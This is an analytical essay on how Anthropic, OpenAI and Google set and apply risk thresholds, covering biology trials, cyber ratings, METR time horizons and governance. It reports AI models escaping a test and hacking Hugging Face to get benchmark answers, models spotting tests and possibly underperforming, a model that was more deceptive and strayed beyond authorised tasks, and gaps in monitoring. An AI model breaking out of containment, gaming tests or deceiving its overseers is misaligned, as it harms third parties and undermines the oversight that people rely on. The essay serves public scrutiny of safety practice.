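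Through its revisions up to version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept its central public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. But by February 2026 the company was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed the policy's thresholds. In a note on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached even the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

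Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, came out two weeks later, on February 24. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version presents these in adjacent columns. For automated research, for example, the industry column calls for a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic cannot promise to meet that standard by itself, but its own column includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

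Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on the assumption that other developers would not pause too, which is uncertain. Anthropic partly allows for this uncertainty in its policy by promising to delay development if it clearly leads on highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk.

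The rewrite also created a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports the results. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways round its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and reported that it had finished on October 6, 2026.

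This goal compares results with an outside group, so it is harder to meet through activity alone. Another goal was to *launch* a set of unusually ambitious security projects. Anthropic had done so by April 2026 and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. If it had stopped at the launch, it would have recorded a success in the roadmap before anyone knew whether the projects had improved security.

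In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, praised the Roadmap and Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything in return. On balance, GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice.

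The new policy gives outsiders more information about models below a threshold and less assurance about what Anthropic will do with models above it. A company could in principle combine regular reports with firm limits. Anthropic's argument against unconditional limits is about its competitors, not about whether graded information is useful.

### Past a level

Google's first critical level for AI that speeds up AI research applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Because of this wording, Google can confirm that a model has reached the level only after the acceleration has begun, although it can use alerts before then.

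A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in this area if it shows either of two signs. The early sign is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The late sign is that, for several months, improvements that took a whole model generation in 2024 take a fifth of the time.

Anthropic's threshold also has two parts. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Alternatively, Anthropic itself can meet it if "we observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. "Double" is more demanding than it may seem. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of

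$$3 \times 3 = 9$$

If progress in one year brings a ninefold gain, doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of $9 \times 9 = 81$ rather than 18. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive could still be far below that rate.

In July 2026 Anthropic further clarified that the threshold remains unmet if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that a steady trend is likely to continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. This choice is defensible for that purpose, but it means AI could take over more and more of the research without meeting the threshold, as long as something else, such as a shortage of compute, slows progress by a similar amount. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

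Thresholds for misuse depend on a different choice, the baseline for measuring uplift. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, and Google uses one without generative AI. Fixed baselines keep small gains from adding up unnoticed. If four successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by 5 percentage points, the fourth adds only 5 points over the third but 20 over the fixed baseline.

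Once a model is over the threshold, developers may again compare it with other models when deciding what safeguards are enough. Google may take into account that similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

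Anthropic can also argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. If Anthropic relies heavily on that argument in deciding to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms.

These clauses make sense for a company considering what difference its own release would make. But the total risk from all developers' models also matters to the public. If several developers each point to the others' weak safeguards, they could all relax their own while every model remained above the same capability threshold.

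OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In 2025 the company had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. When OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra was Critical, its post still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework.

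On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company was then still working on a framework to codify these practices. The proposal would apply whether or not the model had crossed a threshold, so it would extend scrutiny to models that the 2025 rules do not cover.

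### Who applies the rules

The frameworks' texts cannot show how the companies apply them. Much depends on who interprets words such as "meaningful", "substantially" and "acceptable", and how. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides and may do so without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any resulting plans.

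Informed readers can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

Five days after that review, Anthropic declared in a financial filing that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI progress. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself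 did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts both expected and observed progress. Anyone who checked only the newest model's result would have missed that the company had met its threshold.

| Developer and version | Levels per risk | What "below" permits | Early warning level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 3.1 (April 2026) | Weapons: one tracked, one critical. Cyberattacks and manipulation: one critical each. AI research and misalignment: one tracked, two critical | Further development and release, if the model reaches no tracked or critical level | Alert thresholds before critical levels, which Google may adjust | An unnamed "governance function" |
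| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Two, High and Critical, for each of three tracked risks | Below High, release without the safeguards that High requires | No named level; indicative test scores, and early work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision |
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons: two. Misaligned AI and automated research: one each | No automatic clearance; Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models | No separate alert level in the policy | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks |

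## Tests and trials near the thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for some models as a precaution, without establishing that any of them had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explains that its models had in some cases clearly approached a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had passed it. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

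By February 2026, the company's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. This put the company in the "zone of ambiguity", where it could not make a strong argument that a given model's risk was either low or high.

### How a biology test stops giving answers

Part of the difficulty is that the thresholds are imprecise. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compared six developers' biology thresholds and found slight variations on the idea that a model should not significantly help people with limited expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon. Developers have not agreed what "significantly" means, so each has to use its own judgement. The brief advises them to combine several kinds of evidence, because a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive, but adds that the right combination is still unclear.

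Quick tests also become less informative as models improve. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that any dangerous model would do well on a set of biology questions. While models are generally weak, both good and bad scores are informative. If only one in ten harmless models does well, the new model has an 81% chance of doing badly, which would show that it isn't dangerous. If it does well, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 10% to 53%.

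Now suppose that models get better at biology in general, and nine in ten harmless ones do well. A bad score would still clear the new model, but the chance of getting one has dropped to 9%. A good score now raises the chance of danger only from 10% to 11%. If $p$ is the developer's initial estimate and $q$ is the share of harmless models that do well, then

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{good score})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

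As $q$ approaches 1, the result approaches $p$, which is what the developer believed before running the test.

These invented numbers illustrate two opposite mistakes in reading a saturated test. A developer might treat a good score as harmless because every model gets one. Or a reader who remembers when good scores were rare might treat one as proof of danger, and be wrong nearly nine times in ten.

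Anthropic avoided the first mistake by adding safeguards, at what it calls a reasonable cost to the company. But it had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

### A laboratory trial with novices

A controlled trial can measure uplift more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far in a physical laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders. It gave input on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

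The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The internet-only group could use search engines, YouTube and discussion forums, but could not post questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning their group.

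The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with up to 39 four-hour sessions each. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The virus was a stand-in that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence, which models how someone might build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues decided before the trial that the main result would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

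Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

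The main result also saturated, this time at the bottom of the scale. Of the 153 participants, 144 scored "not completed", whether they had given up in the first week or nearly produced the virus. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at partial progress, and found more signs that AI helped.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
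| Grew cells successfully, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with AI than without it reached every step except the last one in assembling the DNA. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

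These results are only suggestive. The researchers chose the pooled model after seeing the data, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but met it among those who attended regularly (P = 0.025). Significance is itself a yes-or-no threshold, and the two results fell on opposite sides of it even though little else changed between the analyses.

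### Good test scores and clumsy hands

Hong and colleagues chose models for the trial that did well on biology benchmarks. The models ran without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured something closer to inherent risk than residual risk. The models still didn't help novices much in the laboratory.

Participants' activity records suggest some reasons. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

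Novices did much better with AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one coding task about DNA fragments, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The only benchmark without a gain was a set of long-form virology questions, where novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it.

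The two experiments suggest that knowledge tests made the models of mid-2025 look more dangerous than they were, at least when used by untrained people who must do the work by hand. A developer that treated high benchmark scores as proof that a model had crossed its threshold would probably have been too pessimistic. Frontier Model Forum's brief notes that information alone may not get someone past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory or acquiring dangerous materials.

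But the trial doesn't show that Anthropic's precaution was unnecessary. It cannot rule out an increase in an attacker's chance of success from 6.6% to 17%, which would be serious if the result were a pandemic. The participants had only 156 hours each, with no homework and no help from other people, whereas Anthropic's 2024 threshold, as quoted in the brief, was based on attackers with funding and up to a year.

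In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The laboratory and materials were free, the DNA task was simplified, and nobody had to combine the steps into one continuous project. There is no good way to tell whether these differences outweigh the ones that made the trial harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why a trial is out of date when it ends

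Hong and colleagues gave participants the leading June 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants also got access to GPT-5, which was released during the trial, on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the last session. The paper came out on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Anthropic describes the same problem with an extensive laboratory trial it supported, saying that by the time such a study is finished, "more powerful models are available".

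Faster publication would help only a little, because the trials themselves are slow. Novices need weeks to learn the techniques, and cells take days to grow. The low success rates also mean that a larger trial is needed, which would take longer to organise.

The delay matters more when a trial finds that a model does not give novices dangerous help, because the next model may do so. A finding that a model does give such help will usually still hold for its successors, since a stronger model is unlikely to be less useful unless its safeguards are better. Slow trials are therefore better at confirming danger than at ruling it out, but a developer that wants to release a new model without extra safeguards needs to rule it out.

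A developer can run a quick test on the day a model finishes training, so the result is up to date. But once nearly every model passes, the test barely distinguishes between them. In early 2026, Anthropic could not determine from either quick tests or trials whether its newest model was over the threshold.

### Astra and the Critical level

Evaluators can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks much more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons. They can give the model a copy of real software, ask it to find a flaw nobody knows about, and see whether its attack works. The software's maker can then fix the flaw.

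This is roughly how OpenAI came to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, a level for models that can attack well-defended systems in new ways without a human guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026), OpenAI officials told reporters that Astra could find more vulnerabilities than the company's best public model with less computing power.

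OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite yes in less than a month. Anthropic's uncertainty about biology had lasted at least nine months by February 2026. A working attack on real software is a much more direct kind of evidence than a set of exam questions, and evaluators can collect it in days. (The work needs secure containment, as OpenAI had recently found when its agents escaped from a test and hacked the platform Hugging Face.)

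However, a demonstration can show that a model has a capability, such as finding serious flaws in browsers, but not that it lacks one. A model that finds nothing may still succeed against other software, with better tools, or on the hundredth attempt.

Graded results from an outside evaluator show more clearly how much Astra had improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one suite of simulated attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Astra solved 20 of the 22 smaller challenges in another suite at least once, so that suite can measure little further improvement.

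Irregular's hardest suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and it sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Astra did better than Sol on the first three levels, but most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved an Elite one. A model can fail most of the Medium challenges and still be Critical, because one unknown flaw in a widely used browser could be enough for an attacker to cause great harm.

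OpenAI had rated several earlier models, including Sol, as High, the level below Critical. The rating stayed the same however much better each new High model was at hacking, so anyone who followed only the ratings would have seen no change and then a sudden jump to Critical. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so a later model that solved every Elite challenge would get the same rating as Astra.

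OpenAI still released Astra after it reached the top level. Two days after OpenAI announced the rating, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release and called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. By then OpenAI had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber use, which is what an if-then commitment is meant to ensure. The safety of the release now depends on whether those protections are good enough, which the capability rating does not measure.

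### Autonomy and research tests that run out of hard tasks

For autonomy and AI research, developers want to know how much work a model can do by itself. Many of their tests are programming tasks that a computer can check. Models have become so good at these tasks that the tests no longer show what a model can't do. This is one reason Anthropic found it hard in early 2026 to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

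METR tries to avoid the problem with a scale that has no fixed maximum. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. In simplified form, if a task takes a person $t$ hours, the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

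where $b$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. With $b$ equal to 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A model's time horizon can rise indefinitely, but METR can measure it only if some tasks are long enough for the model to fail. Suppose the longest tasks in the suite take eight hours, and there are 31 of them. A model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 26 of them, and a model with an 80-hour horizon about 28. That difference of two tasks is small enough to be luck, even though one model's horizon is twice as long as the other's.

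METR faced a version of this problem in 2026. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its progress report (METR, 2026). In January it expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to its announcement (METR, 2026). Soon afterwards it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The graded measure could hardly distinguish a model that can do most of a day's work from one that can do more than a week's, even though it had not reached a maximum.

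The next expansion came in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, making a suite's tasks twice as long keeps it useful for only about 3.6 months more, and making them ten times as long adds about a year.

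Longer tasks are also expensive to time. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator has to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. Human time is also becoming a less useful measure, because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgement and that no computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

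Tasks that are hard to score still leave room for higher scores, so they can show improvement, and Kinniment and colleagues do find some. They also suggest that high scores on checkable tasks exaggerate how close models are to replacing researchers, much as scores on biology questions exaggerated how much models would help in a laboratory. But a person has to read and judge each answer to a hard-to-score task, which is slow and subjective. Capabilities are getting harder to measure because models already score near the maximum on the tests that are easy to score.

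Replacing tests also makes trends harder to follow, because scores on the old and new versions may not be comparable. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations less than three weeks after releasing Astra and added the model's results on the new versions to its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). Testing the same model on both versions is the simplest way to relate the two sets of scores.

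An evaluator can also skip the tests and look at how fast research is going. METR did this, with extensive access to the company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

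Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the normal rate, which is almost exactly METR's central estimate and well inside its interval. Measuring the outcome directly also left it unclear whether the threshold had been crossed. Unlike the score on a saturated test, though, the estimate can still change. If the next estimate were 4, with an interval from 3 to 5, the whole interval would be above the threshold.

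However, outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could share its overall conclusions and listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as a sign that AI could begin to improve itself rapidly within a year, but METR has "significant uncertainty" about how to interpret what it saw.

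### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that a model performs as well as it can. A model that detects a test might behave differently than it would in ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often detect tests. Small inconsistencies in a simulated environment, such as a tool that returns implausible data, can reveal the test.

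The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do, so the figure doesn't show that the model recognises capability tests as often. It also doesn't show that the model acts on its suspicion.

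Even so, the possibility weakens a "below threshold" result. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test doesn't find it. If a model with the ability would always show it, the chance falls to zero. If such a model would hide the ability 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 5%, and if it would do so 20% of the time, to 17%. A developer that wants to rule out a catastrophe can't ignore a chance that large, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a model would hide an ability.

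This problem affects results *above* the threshold much less. A model can deliberately fail to hack a browser, but it can't fake a successful attack if evaluators check it. Astra's Critical rating would therefore stand even if the model had recognised every test.

Test awareness and saturation therefore damage different tests. When nearly every model passes an easy test, there are few failures that could be faked. Harder tests, such as METR's long tasks or Irregular's Elite challenges, still produce failures. Developers would like to treat these failures as reassuring, but models could be underperforming deliberately.

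Evaluators can check whether test results are misleading. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that such underperformance was unlikely and that the review caught many cases of the model cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the measured capabilities could be misleading.

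This check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. InfoQ notes that Astra's system card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

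Comparing cases where a model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't might show whether suspicion changes its behaviour. But when the model suspects a test in 96% of cases, only about 40 in every 1,000 are left for the second group, and those may be unusual in other ways. Whether the model suspects a test has become another yes-or-no measure that gives nearly the same result every time.

OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents look for misbehaviour. This evidence may be more trustworthy because a model working on a real task has less reason to think it is being tested. However, internal use begins only after the developer has decided that the model is safe enough for it, and that decision still has to rest on the earlier tests.

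## Incidents and decisions the thresholds did not capture

A test of a dangerous capability can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym when the models left the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test, and they succeeded.

### The Hugging Face incident

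The escape began on July 9 and the attack on July 11, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 21 (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and accessed credentials and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report, cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also found that the models had used four accounts on other services. As of July 28, it had found nothing else as serious.

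One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High for cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated. OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't include the prototype's rating, but it cannot have been Critical, because Astra later became the first model to receive that rating from OpenAI.

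OpenAI's framework therefore had a threshold for this kind of risk. Officially, neither model had reached the top level, but several critics thought they had. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model. If it was, the framework's rule for Critical models required OpenAI to halt its development. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was conducting a thorough review.

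The critics have a reasonable case. A model is Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened" targets from only a high-level goal, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. But someone has to judge whether Hugging Face counts as hardened and whether the attack was new. A model can also qualify by finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models had crossed the line, but told Nolan it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough to meet that condition. The same facts could therefore mean a halt to development or no change, depending on how OpenAI interpreted these conditions.

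### Safeguards that applied at other times

The High rating did little to prevent the incident because most of the safeguards attached to it apply only at particular stages. OpenAI requires protections against misuse when it releases a model rated High for cybersecurity, and protections against misaligned behaviour when it uses one internally on a large scale. The incident happened during a capability test, which is not a release and is at best arguably large-scale internal use. OpenAI had also reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities.

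Testing models this way makes sense because a test with every protection switched on would underestimate what an attacker could get from a model. But it also means the model is most dangerous when the developer knows least about it. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company already had good enough protections but was not using them where it needed them.

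OpenAI was also not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. But the research group Epoch AI wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led it to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. OpenAI also acknowledged in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that with hindsight "some early signals" inside the company could have led to an earlier response. Graded evidence of the danger was available, but it did not lead to stronger protection in time.

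In an earlier dispute, in February 2026, critics said that OpenAI had not put the required protections against misalignment in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to be rated High for cybersecurity. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. OpenAI's framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, so the company's reading is possible but not obvious. The framework also has no levels for autonomy, so outsiders had no published standard for checking the claim. The models in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days.

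A capability threshold also covers only what a model can do, not what it tends to do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the simulated tests. Astra never did, although it is better at hacking and has the more severe rating. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because OpenAI's newer models are also better at recognising tests, and a model that recognised this one would have had a reason to behave well.

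### OpenAI's response in August

OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's post cites both the incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI would have changed in response to either one alone.

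The new rules closed part of the gap in monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and its main training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the work.

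This rule still contains a threshold, but it is far below Critical and applies before release. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a reason to have some cut-off. But a model slightly weaker than Sol may not be much safer, so OpenAI could monitor a sample of the weaker models' work to make protection decrease gradually below the cut-off.

OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, whereas the framework focuses on what a model can do and the safeguards required at each capability level. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing the company's protections by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protections at release. This makes it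 harder to overlook a test just because no release is planned.

### An espionage campaign without a threshold

The Hugging Face incident involved a risk that had a threshold, but Anthropic had no threshold for the risk behind an incident it reported in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how a group used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

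Anthropic's policy at the time listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic committed to testing for this capability but set no level that would trigger any action, so no Claude model had an official rating for cyberattacks. The ASL-3 safeguards on some models, the strictest Anthropic had yet used, targeted chemical and biological weapons and had little to do with hacking.

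After discovering the campaign in September, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the organisations affected, worked with the authorities and improved its detection of this kind of misuse. Version 3.4 of its policy still had no cyber threshold in July 2026.

A threshold might not have helped. OpenAI had one for cybersecurity throughout 2025, and its High level includes automating attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets". But OpenAI did not release a model it treated as High until February 2026, three months after Anthropic's report. OpenAI's models were different from Claude, and OpenAI may have rated them correctly. Still, if Anthropic had applied a similar threshold in a similar way, Claude might well have been below it during the campaign. Anthropic found the campaign through its ordinary monitoring for misuse, which did not depend on a rating.

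### A model held back for its behaviour

A developer can also hold back a model for reasons that no capability threshold covers. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

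A capability rating could not have produced this decision. OpenAI had already released the first Astra model despite its Critical rating, so the same rating would not have distinguished GPT-6.1 from a model the company was willing to release. OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level for deception, but it does count alignment as a safeguard. The company can argue that a dangerous model is safe enough partly because it shows very few signs of misaligned behaviour, and bad results in alignment tests would undermine that argument. The decision was therefore consistent with the framework, but it rested on company standards, and outsiders did not know what results were needed to pass.

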